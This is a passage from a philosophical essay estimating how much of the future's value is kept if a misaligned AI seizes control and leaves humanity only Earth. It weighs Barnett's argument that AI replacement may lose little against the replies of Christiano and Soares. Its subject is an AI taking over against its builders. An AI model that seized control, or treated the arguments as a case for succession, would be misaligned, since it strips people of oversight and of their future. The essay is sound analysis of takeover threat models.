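The LessWrong writer Wei Dai argued in 2014 that the parliament should have made its most important deal long ago. In his example, Tom is a total utilitarian, and Eve cares mainly about herself and the near future. Neither yet knows how much computation the universe can support. They think it equally likely to be about 10^120 operations or a number too large to write out in ordinary notation. Tom promises Eve a million dollars if the universe turns out to be the smaller kind, and she promises him $100,000 if it is the larger kind. Eve likes the deal because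 she stands to gain more than she could lose, and Tom likes it because he thinks almost everything that matters depends on the larger universe.

Delegates in a moral parliament could make the same trade with votes. Those who care about using as many resources as possible would give up influence in small universes for influence in large ones. Our reachable universe appears to be small, so delegates who care little about astronomical waste should now be in charge, and the parliament would be content with Earth if they are.

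In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai acknowledges that a total utilitarian might not accept this. Nobody actually made the deal, and it is controversial whether we should keep bargains that we merely would have made. Dai also found in 2014 that he still seemed to care about astronomical waste. But he pointed out that a parliament without such trades can choose one policy even when every theory in it either prefers another or is indifferent between them.

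A commenter thought the imaginary deal was unnecessary, because a donor who splits her money between present and future causes already has a reason to give more to the present if she learns that the future is smaller than she hoped. But that reason is much weaker than Dai's. The future is still vast on a linear view, so she might move very little of her money.

Even if we honour the deal, the linear delegates might not have sold all their votes. Suppose they begin with 10 percent of the votes, and everyone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the universe is vast. The low-limit delegates value a vote equally in either kind of universe, so they expect little from the 90 percent they hold in the vast kind. They would sell all of it for anything more than

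0.9 × 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.9 percent

of the votes here. The linear delegates would pay all 10 percent if they had to. The agreement could therefore leave them with anything from none of the votes to about 9 percent, depending on who is better at bargaining. They are more likely to lose everything if vast universes seemed probable from the start, because the votes there would then cost more.

The deal also changes only who decides, not how good an outcome is on the linear view. If that view is correct, a humanity left with only Earth has still lost nearly all of the future's value.

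## Could the AI's own use of space be worth something?

The estimates so far have mostly left out whatever good or harm the AI does with the rest of the universe.

On a linear view, a tiny amount of good would be enough to change the answer. Let r be the humans' share of the reachable resources, and let a be the value the AI produces per unit of resources, as a fraction of what the best feasible future would produce. If humans use their reservation as well as the best feasible future would, then

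share kept = r + (1 − r) × a ≈ r + a

If humans keep one solar system out of 10^22, r is 10^-22. The AI's projects are then worth more than anything humans could do with that solar system once a exceeds about 10^-22. An AI would reach that level if it used one star in the whole reachable universe as well as an ideal society would and wasted all the others. If it used one star that well in each of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, the result would be worth 20 billion times the most humans could achieve with their solar system. If we measure by light, the threshold rises to 10^-20, because most stars are dimmer than the Sun. If humans have only the sunlight that reaches Earth, it falls to 4.5 × 10^-30.

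Even a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI's cosmos is worth a thousandth of the best future adds 10^-12 to the expected share, which is ten billion times what the human solar system adds. Anyone who gives 10^-22 as the final answer on a linear view is therefore claiming to be almost certain that the AI will produce nothing of value, or that the chances of good and bad cancel out almost perfectly. Otherwise the answer is an estimate of a, which depends on what the AI values and what kinds of minds it creates, and hardly at all on Earth.

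### Replacement or loss?

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning about astronomical waste doesn't carry over to AI. An asteroid that sterilised Earth might leave the galaxies empty for good, but AIs that destroyed humanity would presumably build a civilisation of their own, which could settle those galaxies. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be terrible for the eight billion people now alive, but intelligence from Earth could still spread through space. Under custody, those eight billion people would survive too. If Barnett is right, custody might lose very little of the future's value, on a view where it doesn't matter who flourishes.

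A commenter, David Denkenberger, replied that the long-run stakes disappear only if AI-run and human-run futures are almost exactly equal in value. Barnett takes a figure of 10^23 future lives from Bostrom. The eight billion people alive now are 8 × 10^-14 of that number, so a difference of more than about one part in 10^13 between the two futures would outweigh all their lives. With the 10^52 lives used earlier, the futures would have to match to one part in 10^42, and nobody can predict an AI's values nearly that precisely.

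Barnett answered that preventing a takeover might only delay the loss of human control. If so, preventing it would gain a period of control that is very short by astronomical standards, not the whole difference between two cosmic futures. Denkenberger also thinks that humans will probably lose control eventually, but he pointed out that Barnett's answer works only if that loss is certain. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control for good puts 10^-9 × 10^23 = 10^14 lives at stake, more than 10,000 times the present population.

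Most of this exchange is about what preventing a takeover would achieve, whereas custody is permanent by definition. Denkenberger's point that the two futures would be equally valuable only by an extraordinary coincidence is right, and it does apply here. But it doesn't establish how large the difference is, or even which future is better. He says the vast majority of people expect the AI-run future to be worse. Another commenter asked whether the dinosaurs would have approved of what came after them. That question is a reason to distrust our own bias, but it isn't evidence that an AI would do anything worthwhile.

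### Which AIs would be good successors?

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs we should be happy to see flourish. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must therefore achieve at least 90 percent of the value an aligned AI would. He tentatively guessed that what unaligned AIs do for their own ends would recover about 25 percent of the expected value lost by building them. He added that more thought could lower this to 0 or raise it above 90 percent.

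A quarter of the value would be more than 10^21 times what humans could achieve with one solar system. But Christiano's baseline is a future with aligned AI, and if people would use aligned AI badly, a quarter of its value could be a small part of the value of the best feasible future. It is also unclear whether he means an unaligned AI that people would build by accident or one they had chosen carefully, which matters because under custody nobody has chosen the AI.

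Christiano supports the idea of good successors partly with the golden rule. He would feel uneasy about the people of Earth cheating the people of Alpha Centauri, for much the same reasons he would feel uneasy about one country cheating another. Our relationship with an unaligned AI might be similar, since we have all the power only because we got here first.

Christiano then describes a thought experiment he admits is implausible. Engineers simulate a planet until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its people the real world and hand over control. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive one from another, which seems better for everyone than a 10 percent risk of extinction. Ruthless civilisations could cheat by accepting a world without giving one up, so the engineers would test the simulated people first and release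 only those willing to make the same offer. He doubts that it would matter much if the simulated planets were 10 percent smaller than real ones, or if the engineers had helped evolution along. If he is right, some AIs that nobody had aligned with human wishes would be good successors.

A reader objected that we would trust such a civilisation only because we expected its values to be like ours, which would make it aligned. The disagreement is partly about the word "aligned", which Christiano uses for an AI that is trying to do what its operators want. But the thought experiment is about minds that evolved much as ours did, so it gives little reassurance about an AI produced by commercial training.

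Christiano doesn't think that just any AI would make good use of space. People who are relaxed about the future often compare AIs to children, who grow up and make their own kind of art. He thinks it is just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and asks whether we would be happy for an automated PepsiCo to spread through the universe maximising something like profit. He also separates whether an AI deserves moral consideration from whether its goals are good, since a conscious AI could deserve kindness from us and still want to fill the galaxies with things of no value.

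An AI with worthless goals might still do some good by accident. For example, it might want a certain kind of object to exist, and these objects might happen to be conscious and enjoy themselves. Christiano thinks we still probably wouldn't get a morally significant amount of valuable experience, because nobody would be optimising for it. This fits Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument that the best uses of resources are far better than typical ones. These arguments give us good reason to expect *a* to be small, but not to expect it to be below 10^-22. If the side effect were a trillionth as valuable as the best use of the same resources, it would still be worth ten billion times as much as the human solar system.

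### Would the AI's minds feel anything?

Barnett made a fuller case in 2024 that unaligned AIs could have moral value. He argued that paperclip maximisers, the standard example of AIs with a pointless goal, could still take conscious satisfaction in making paperclips. A person's wish for a luxury watch seems to him no worthier than an AI's wish for a paperclip, and fulfilling either wish could be good for the one who has it. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Leading theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and an AI could process information in the same ways.

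The AI safety researcher Nate Soares disagrees, though he believes machines can be people and hopes the future will be full of them. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he writes that he would count a future of strange artificial minds having their own kind of fun as a win, but he doesn't expect a misaligned AI to produce one. Bostrom uses the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for a dazzling civilisation in which nobody feels anything. Barnett answers that this worry depends on assuming that only biological brains can produce moral value. Soares doesn't assume that, so Barnett's answer doesn't address his view.

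Soares argued in 2022 that consciousness probably depends on particular, fairly accidental features of how humans evolved, and that an AI could be extremely capable without them. He imagines a time machine that tries a random series of actions and resets the universe unless the result is full of paperclips. The machine would seem to overcome every obstacle through brilliant planning, although it does no thinking. He also notes that a dog sneezes for the same reasons we do, but it doesn't follow that the dog then says "I sneezed" to itself. Likewise, the processes that produce experience may be additional to those that produce intelligent behaviour.

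The time machine shows that achieving goals doesn't require consciousness in principle. It is weaker evidence about real AIs, which can't reset the universe and so have to model the world, plan and remember, and those abilities might come with consciousness. The octopus is not decisive evidence for Barnett either, because octopuses and humans both evolved, and Soares claims that training will follow a different path. We can't tell from either argument whether the minds an AI builds for its own purposes would feel anything.

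Soares puts the chance at about 90 percent that fewer than 1 percent of random superintelligent AIs would be conscious. He calls these numbers off-the-cuff and says this one may be too extreme. Even so, it implies that in the remaining 10 percent of cases at least one AI in a hundred would be conscious, so the overall chance for any given AI is at least

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

If a conscious AI's cosmos were worth a millionth of the best future, this one-in-a-thousand chance would add 10^-9 to the expected share. For *a* to be as low as the value of a human reservation, Soares would have to be vastly more confident than he is, or expect bad experiences to offset the good ones.

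The AI's experiences might also be nothing like ours. A commenter on Barnett's 2026 essay suggested that AIs might have only brief experiences that begin and end with each task, or that a whole AI civilisation might be a single mind. We wouldn't know how to count such minds even if we were sure they were conscious.

### What would it want to do with the stars?

Barnett thinks a misaligned AI's preferences will probably resemble human ones, without matching them exactly, because developers train AIs on huge amounts of human writing. If AIs are conscious, he also thinks it seems natural that some of them would care about conscious experience. He adds that few people are total utilitarians or strongly want to fill space with happy minds, so an AI wouldn't need very lofty values to do as well as humans by total utilitarian standards.

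But the AI could understand human values without sharing them, as Barnett accepts. Soares expects its values to be very different from ours. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, which led to love, play and curiosity, whereas developers select AIs for performing well on difficult tasks. Soares thinks evolved aliens would probably have more in common with us than an AI trained this way. He expects that, by default, the AI would fill space with "molecular squiggles", tiny structures that happen to score highly on whatever goal its training left it with.

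Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger sort futures into seven grades:

| Grade | What the future is like |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | achieves at least 95% of the possible value |
| Weak utopia | achieves less, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations |
| Pretty good | at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 |
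| Conscious meh | worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe, and with a lot of experience |
| Unconscious meh | the same, but with little or no experience |
| Weak dystopia | worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | about as bad as physically possible |

Their example of "unconscious meh" is a universe of molecular squiggles. The grades are useful for comparing broad outcomes, but they are too coarse to show whether the AI's cosmos would be worth more than a human reservation. Both kinds of "meh" start at the value of an empty universe. A future worth a billionth of the best one would presumably also be "meh", yet it would be worth ten trillion times as much as a utopia around one star. "Little or no experience" could also include a galaxy full of happy minds.

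The rounding creates a similar problem. Soares gives strong dystopia a probability of "~0", meaning more than zero but less than half a percent. If such a future would be as bad as the best one would be good, a probability of 0.1 percent would subtract 0.001 from the expected share, which is 10^19 times as much as the human solar system adds.

An indifferent AI would presumably have killed everyone, so one that leaves humans alive on Earth probably has at least a little regard for them or expects to gain something by trade. Such an AI might be more likely than most misaligned AIs to use some of its territory well.

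The chance that an AI would do something valuable with space depends partly on what kind of regard it has for others. In the discussion of Soares's post, Christiano argued that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, and that AIs might too. He meant respect for creatures that already exist. An AI with only this motive could leave people alone on Earth and fill everything else with worthless squiggles. Another participant doubted that this respect would survive reflection, and expected to care more about the best minds that could exist than about those already alive. An AI that reasoned this way would be dangerous for people on Earth, but it might fill space with minds that had very good lives.

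Suppose the AI devotes a trillionth of its resources to something people would recognise as kindness, and uses that share as well as the best future would. Then a is 10^-12, ten billion times the threshold. But another participant asked why an AI that was one-trillionth kind wouldn't also have a trillionth of some other human-like motive, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies. Christiano agreed that the AI might want things for humans that conflict with what they want for themselves. Training on human writing could pass on cruelty as well as kindness, so if an AI's values resemble ours, its use of space is more likely to matter but could be good or bad. Competition between AIs might also erode slight motives of both kinds before any AI was secure enough to act on them.

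The usual behavior of current AI models is weak evidence of what an AI that had seized control would value. Barnett wrote in January 2026 that current models appear ethical and thoughtful in the vast majority of conversations, and that he saw no evidence that this was an elaborate deception. That may bear on how likely a takeover is, but custody assumes that an AI has already taken control against its builders' intentions, which current models haven't done.

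What AIs say about their own feelings is also poor evidence, because models learn from human descriptions of feeling. Christiano warns that companies will be able to optimise AIs to seem sympathetic, so an AI with the goals of PepsiCo might seem more human than we do. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to keep them from threatening humanity without mistreating them. Their argument starts from the possibility that AIs will matter morally, and leaves open whether the AI that took over would matter and what it would do with a galaxy.

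### Pleasure, satisfied wishes and achievement

The value of the AI's cosmos also depends on what makes a life go well. Under hedonism, only pleasure and pain count. If nobody there feels anything, a is zero however successful the AI is. If its minds do feel something, a depends on how they feel while they work, not on how many paperclips they make.

A commenter on Barnett's 2024 argument thought AIs would spend far more time producing than consuming, because production allows further production while consumption uses resources up. Clever workers might not need pain to motivate them, since they could see which actions were dangerous, but fear and stress might still be useful. A hedonist could therefore consider a perfectly efficient AI economy very good or very bad, depending on how the AI had designed its workers.

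Preference accounts hold that a life goes well when its owner gets what it wants. On some versions, consciousness isn't necessary, as Barnett points out. An unconscious AI that filled the universe with paperclips would then have achieved something good for itself. How much this adds to the total depends on how many separate beings have their wishes satisfied. The reachable starlight could power about 4 × 10^43 human-like minds on present chips. If the AI counts as one being with one satisfied preference, and that preference counts as much as one good life, then

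a = 1 / (4 × 10^43) = 2.5 × 10^-44

If the AI is a single agent and all agents count equally, ten billion satisfied people on Earth would count ten billion times as much as the AI. If the AI instead consists of 4 × 10^43 separate agents that all get what they want, a is close to 1. The same physical universe could therefore be worth almost nothing or almost everything, depending on how we divide it into agents. Giving more weight to stronger preferences could make even a single AI count for a lot, but nobody knows how to compare the strength of its preference with ours.

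Many people will also doubt that paperclips can make any life go well. Barnett's comparison with a luxury watch is partly fair, but most people who want a watch also want friends, health and an interesting life.

Objective-list accounts say that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for us whether or not we enjoy or want them. The AI would know and achieve more than any human, and it might have something like friendship if trust were useful among its parts. But it would need to work out the laws of physics only once. After that, another galaxy would add little knowledge unless it contained new minds to acquire it, so value might level off even though the AI seems to do well on this list.

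People who accept such a list still have to decide whether knowledge and achievement count when nobody experiences them. Soares says that an empty art gallery is very different from one with somebody in it to enjoy the art. But he also thinks people might, on reflection, prefer a universe of unconscious aliens with a strange history and culture to an empty one. That would add little value to a universe of squiggles, which have no history or culture. A reader of Christiano's essay said he could be glad that humanity had left a permanent mark on the universe, even if the mark was paperclips. Another reader couldn't understand why the mark would matter if nobody was left to see it.

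Some people would give the AI's minds no weight on any account of welfare, because they care specifically about humanity's future. For them, a is zero by assumption, and the share of the future's value that is kept depends entirely on the reservation. Barnett regards their view as a form of prejudice in favour of one's own species.

### An empty cosmos, a good one and a cruel one

The AI might fill the cosmos with activity that nobody experiences, with minds whose lives are good on balance, or with minds that suffer. The table assumes that humans run a common-sense utopia around one star. In the linear column, their use of that star is worth as much as the best future's use of it. The bounded column applies the function x/(x + 1) to good and bad separately, where x is the amount of good or suffering, measured in units of one such utopia.

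| What the AI's cosmos contains | a | Share kept, linear view | Share kept, bounded view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 0 | 10^-22 | 0.5 |
| Kindness with a trillionth of its resources | 10^-12 | 10^-12 | almost 1 |
| Happy workers on 1% of its resources | 10^-5 | 10^-5 | almost 1 |
| Suffering workers on 1% of its resources | −10^-5 | −10^-5 | −0.5 |
| Cruelty with a trillionth of its resources | −10^-12 | −10^-12 | −0.5 |
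| Equal kindness and cruelty, a trillionth each | 0 | 10^-22 | about 10^-20 |

The rows for workers assume that, per unit of resources, their lives are a thousandth as good as the best lives, or bad by the same amount. The exact numbers matter less than how little experience it takes to change the total. On the linear view, the answer is the physical ratio if the cosmos contains no experience, but almost any amount of experience makes it much larger or negative.

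On the bounded view, the human utopia adds 0.5 if nothing else in the cosmos is good, and almost nothing otherwise. A trillionth of the AI's resources equals ten billion solar systems. If the AI uses that fraction kindly, total value is already near the limit and the human utopia adds only about 10^-20. If it uses that fraction cruelly, the suffering subtracts almost 1, which the utopia's 0.5 can't offset. Anyone who concludes that custody keeps half the value must therefore assume either that the AI creates almost no experience or that what happens in its territory doesn't count.

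A difference-making view, which counts only what humanity adds to the universe, doesn't clearly exclude the AI's territory. Humans built the AI, so its minds wouldn't exist without them. If what those minds experience is part of humanity's contribution, the last column still applies. A defender of the view could count only what people do deliberately, but then the AI's effects might not count against the people who made it, which would be odd if a misaligned AI is a disaster for the universe.

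In reply to Christiano, a commenter described how the cruel case could arise, quoting a paper on extreme suffering that he had helped to write. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it might be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that built large numbers of robots or software agents might make them capable of pain if this was efficient, and an AI that had no use for empathy would have no reason to avoid causing pain. The suffering would be a side effect, as it is on factory farms. Such cases would be less common if only minds with a particular kind of self-model can suffer. Soares expects the worst non-human futures to come from conscious aliens, and thinks a misaligned AI would most likely leave squiggles that feel nothing.

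Even rare dystopias can decide the sign of the average. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of no experience, an 8 percent chance that a is 0.01 and a 2 percent chance that it is −0.05. The expected value is

(0.08 × 0.01) − (0.02 × 0.05) = −0.0002

If we lower the chance of suffering from 2 percent to 1 percent and add that percentage point to the empty case, the result becomes +0.0003. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within one percentage point. Both results are more than a billion billion times larger in magnitude than the contribution of a human solar system, so on a linear view we may not know whether custody is better or worse than an empty universe.

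A negative total doesn't mean it would be better for the humans to die, since the AI's workers would suffer just as much without them.

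## What would humans have made of space themselves?

So far, we have measured the loss from an AI taking space against a future that goes exceptionally well. Humans might have fallen far short of that even if they had kept control of space. They could have pursued the wrong goals, fought over the galaxies or never left the solar system. The loss is smaller if we measure it against the future humans would probably have had.

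Let h be the expected value of that future, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Then

share of the expected future kept = share kept / h

If a human-run future were worth 1 percent of the best, h would be 0.01 and every share would be 100 times larger. On a linear view, the share for Earth's sunlight would rise from 4.5 × 10^-30 to 4.5 × 10^-28, and the share for the whole Sun from 10^-20 to 10^-18, which are both still negligible. Earth's sunlight would be worth half of what humans could have expected only if h were about 10^-29.

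The correction matters far more for what the AI does with the rest of space. If its projects are worth a thousandth of the best future, they are worth a tenth as much as a human-run future with an h of 0.01. If they are worth a hundredth of the best future, custody loses nothing on average. So someone who expects little from humans has to expect even less from the AI to think the takeover was a great loss.

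We have to calculate h and the share kept using the same moral view. On a view with a low limit on value, custody might keep 0.8 of the best future's value, but humans with all of space would probably also have done well. Dividing that 0.8 by an h of 0.01 from a linear view would give 80, which is meaningless.

Very different prospects can also have the same average. An h of 0.07 could mean that every human-run future is worth 7 percent of the best, or that there is a 7 percent chance of the best and otherwise almost nothing. Custody loses the same expected value in both cases, even though the most likely human-run future in the second is nearly worthless on this scale.

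### Would people agree on what to aim for?

MacAskill's estimate of h has risen. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he thought a surviving humanity would on average achieve less than 1 percent of what it might. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Moorhouse, says he moved to about 10 percent after encountering some of the essay's arguments, then to between 5 and 10 percent after studying them more closely. The essay gives no calculation for these numbers. If h is 5 to 10 percent, the shares above are only 10 to 20 times larger than they would be if we compared custody with the best future.

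The earlier, lower estimate fits the argument that only a few uses of resources come close to the best. But people could still achieve one of those uses if they aimed for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, most people with power might work out what is truly valuable and want to bring it about.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would happen. People today agree about the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. They would disagree more once everyone had plenty and could optimise for what they ultimately wanted, because theories of wellbeing recommend such different lives. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more, just as two people who set off from the same spot are close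 together after ten metres but could be far apart after 100 miles.

Past moral progress is limited evidence too about what humans would do with space. We got our values from the same history we judge to be progress, so naturally we approve of where it led. Much of that progress also happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't campaign for themselves, and designers could make digital minds that never complain.

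Superintelligent advisers could help people reason better, but people might not take the advice. Someone buying her partner a birthday present may suspect that, after ages of ethical reflection, she would spend the money on strangers instead, but she will probably still buy the present. Wealth also doesn't seem to make people much more generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return.

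The main argument in *Convergence and Compromise* is a dilemma about moral truth. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If there are none, nothing would lead people with different starting points to exactly the same values. Even two committed hedonists could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently, and each might then regard the other's galaxies as nearly wasted.

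This dilemma also weakens the common assumption that humans would agree with each other on reflection while AIs and aliens would not. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more likely that either almost nobody would converge on the same values or many kinds of mind would. In the first case, a human-run future is worth little by any one person's standards. In the second, a misaligned AI might also come to share good values. Either way, the gap between humans and the AI could be smaller than it first appears. But convergence requires good conditions for reflection, and an AI that has seized control to pursue a fixed goal may have no interest in reflecting.

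### Could trade make up for disagreement?

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a future in which only a minority has the right values but can bargain with everyone else. Like the delegates in a moral parliament, people who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to total utilitarians. Superintelligence might help by finding such deals and making contracts that nobody could break.

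Deals are harder when both sides want as many resources as possible. Some such groups could still share. If one values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create beings who have both. But if each group's ideal use of a galaxy is very specific, a compromise may be worth little more to either group than getting half the galaxies for itself. Two groups that worship different gods, for example, would gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with environmentalists.

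If the right view is linear, the value of the future depends heavily on how much its supporters own before any trading. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear goals as in the whole population. If one person in 200 were an altruist, altruists would make up 5 percent of those with linear goals. If everyone with linear goals then got an equal share of nearly all the distant galaxies, and the altruists all had the right values, h would be about 0.05, at the bottom of MacAskill's range. But the altruists would probably disagree with each other, which would make h lower.

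Bargaining also allows threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over her resources. If people carried out even a small fraction of such threats, the harm could outweigh a lot of good. Forethought concludes that on a bounded view that counts good and bad separately, the future would then probably be worth no more than extinction. In that case, dividing by h makes no sense, and a peaceful Earth would be better than a human-run cosmos, as long as the AI didn't fill space with suffering.

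On a bounded view that counts good and bad together, people would probably achieve most of the possible value unless bad things weighed very heavily. So on the views where custody keeps most of the value, its share changes little when we compare it with the future humans would have made instead of the best possible one. The same change raises custody's share on linear views, where it keeps almost nothing.

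All this depends on many people having power. If only a handful controlled space, they would be less likely to include anyone with the right values. The takeover itself is also a reason to lower the estimate. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, points out that a world that only just avoids catastrophe is more likely than others to be badly coordinated. A world where an AI did take over was presumably careless in some ways, so its people might have used space worse than average if the AI had failed.

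### Would human values have drifted anyway?

Human values might have changed beyond recognition even without a takeover. Each generation cares about somewhat different things from the last, and over longer periods variation and selection have changed whole species. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that evolutionary forces could determine the future even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. If such change is inevitable, preventing an AI takeover would only leave space to descendants whose values are also strange to us, and h may be tiny.

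One reply is that drift would be a second catastrophe, which people could also try to prevent. The risk of drift doesn't show that no value would be lost if a misaligned AI took space. Another reply is that drift among ordinary people needn't change what happens to the galaxies. If aligned AIs with fixed goals held most of the power, they could keep pursuing those goals even as people's values on Earth changed.

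The assumption that custody lasts for ever strengthens this reply, because it requires the AI's goals to stay stable. Humans with equally capable aligned AIs could presumably keep their own goals stable too, so it would be odd to treat drift as unavoidable only for humans.

Humans might choose not to stop their values from drifting. A permanent ban on moral change would preserve their mistakes, and enforcing it could require a very oppressive government. Some of the drift would also be an improvement. People in ancient Sumer would probably have found our values alien, but we don't see that as a reason to have kept theirs.

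On a linear view, custody preserves only a tiny share of the future's value, even if a strong form of the argument is right. Suppose a human-run future is worth 0.1 if values stay stable and nothing if they drift, and the chance that they stay stable is 1 percent. Then h is 0.001, and keeping the whole Sun is worth 10^-17 of the expected future.

### Rivals for the galaxies

Humans might also have had to share space with other civilisations. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model "grabby" civilisations in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. These civilisations expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control and stop only when they meet each other. No civilisation like ours can arise in a region that a grabby one already holds.

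Their argument starts from how early humanity seems to have appeared. Evolution may have had to pass several hard steps, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T is proportional to T^n, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Some small stars live about two thousand times as long as the Sun, so if their planets can support advanced life, most civilisations should appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that sees it empty has to appear before then.

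They estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. If e hard steps happened during a habitable period of 5.4 billion years, each step, and the time left over at the end, should last about

5.4 / (e + 1) billion years

on average. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12.5 steps. About 1.1 billion habitable years remain, which suggests 3.9. For the model, they use a middle value of 6 and a plausible range of 3 to 12.

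The estimate of how fast grabby civilisations expand is based on the fact that we see no alien territory. If they spread slowly, we should see large regions of the sky that they have changed. If they spread at more than about half the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so few civilisations have time to see them coming. We would then see no sign of them, even though Hanson and colleagues estimate that they already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe.

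In the model, our descendants would meet another civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would eventually hold between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, neighbouring civilisations would therefore start roughly 370 million to 2.5 billion light years apart. At the same density, the region humans could reach at light speed would hold about 38 billion galaxies, nearly twice Ord's figure. Humanity would therefore hold between three millionths and a thousandth of the galaxies in that region.

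Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* gives two more examples. In one simulated world, about 7,000 grabby civilisations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, and a civilisation from Earth would get about 0.1 percent of the region it could affect. In the other, about 150 appear and Earth's would get 31 percent. The table shows how much each estimate changes the shares for present starlight on a linear view, if the humans use what they keep as well as the best future would.

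| Rivals | Part of the reachable universe open to humans | Share kept with Earth's sunlight | Share kept with the whole Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 4.5 × 10^-30 | 10^-20 |
| About 150 | 31% | 1.5 × 10^-29 | 3 × 10^-20 |
| About 7,000 | 0.1% | 4.5 × 10^-27 | 10^-17 |
| Humans get 3 × 10^7 galaxies | 0.08% | 6 × 10^-27 | 10^-17 |
| Humans get 10^5 galaxies | 0.0003% | 2 × 10^-24 | 4 × 10^-15 |

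Alien rivals matter more than most of the physical uncertainties about reach, since they can raise the shares almost 400,000-fold, but nobody knows whether any exist. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that, given how uncertain we are about the origin of life, there is a large chance that the universe contains little or no alien life, even on optimistic estimates from the literature.

The answer depends partly on how we should reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Center on Long-Term Risk finds that we should then be almost certain of meeting many grabby civilisations. Under one version of the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random member of the civilisations that actually exist. We should then be about 85 percent confident that the region we can affect contains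 no grabby civilisations, unless we are sure that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

These two answers give very different expected values. If there is an 85 percent chance that humans have no rivals and a 15 percent chance that rivals leave them 0.1 percent of the reachable universe, humans could still expect about 85 percent of it, and Earth's share would rise by less than a fifth. The share would rise a thousandfold only if we were more than 99.9 percent sure that rivals exist.

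An empty-looking sky may also be weaker evidence than the model assumes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machines could expand without changing their surroundings in ways we would notice. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes are subtle, we can't infer how fast aliens travel from not seeing them. In that case, some galaxies that seem free might already be claimed.

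### What others would do with the space

If Earth never produced a civilisation that settled space, other civilisations could take some of the galaxies it would have used. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates that they would take 84 percent of those galaxies, or 64 percent on cautious assumptions. In the cautious case, Earth's civilisation would get only 5 percent of the reachable universe on average, and 36 percent of that share would stay empty without it.

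These estimates depend on an unusual way of weighing decisions, in which your choice counts as evidence about what exact copies of you in distant places choose. This gives extra weight to universes with many civilisations. If only the direct effects of your own choice count, rivals would recover much less, according to the same analysis.

Under custody, though, the AI takes the galaxies itself and keeps the rivals out. Suppose that rivals would have taken a fraction o of humanity's territory and produced b times as much value there, per unit of resources, as the best future would. If a is the corresponding figure for the AI and the human reservation is negligible, the share kept compared with an extinction that left the galaxies free is

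(a − o × b) / (1 − o × b)

If o is 0.84, b is 0.05 and the AI's projects are worthless, the result is about −0.04. On an impartial linear view, custody is then worse than an asteroid that killed everyone and left space to others, but no worse than extinction caused by the same AI, which would have kept those others out either way.

In *What Is At Stake?*, Robin Hanson argues that if aliens will fill the universe anyway, two things still depend on us: how our descendants live during the billion years or so before they meet aliens, and how much they influence the mixture of cultures afterwards. People left on Earth might still have good lives for a billion years, but there would be far fewer of them than if humans had settled space, and the AI would meet the aliens instead. Humans would influence that mixture only through what the AI had learned from them or let them contribute.

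### If humans had stayed at home

Humans might never have settled space. If they would have stayed on Earth for good and lived much as they do under the AI's custody, they lose almost nothing compared with what would have happened, though they lose the option of leaving and have to depend on the AI's goodwill. This holds only if the AI leaves them a region as large as the one they would have stayed in. If value is proportional to resources, people who would have used all the Sun's light lose almost everything when the AI leaves them only Earth.

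How likely humans were to expand into space is hard to judge. A Twitter poll by a grabby-aliens researcher implied a median chance of about 40 percent that humanity would become grabby. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's simulated world with 7,000 rivals per observable universe, only about 2.5 percent of civilisations like ours expand. That world was only the best fit to our situation out of a million, but the low percentage reflects a general feature of the self-indication assumption. If we favour universes with many civilisations like ours, we have to explain why so few of them have reached us, and one possible reason is that most never leave home.

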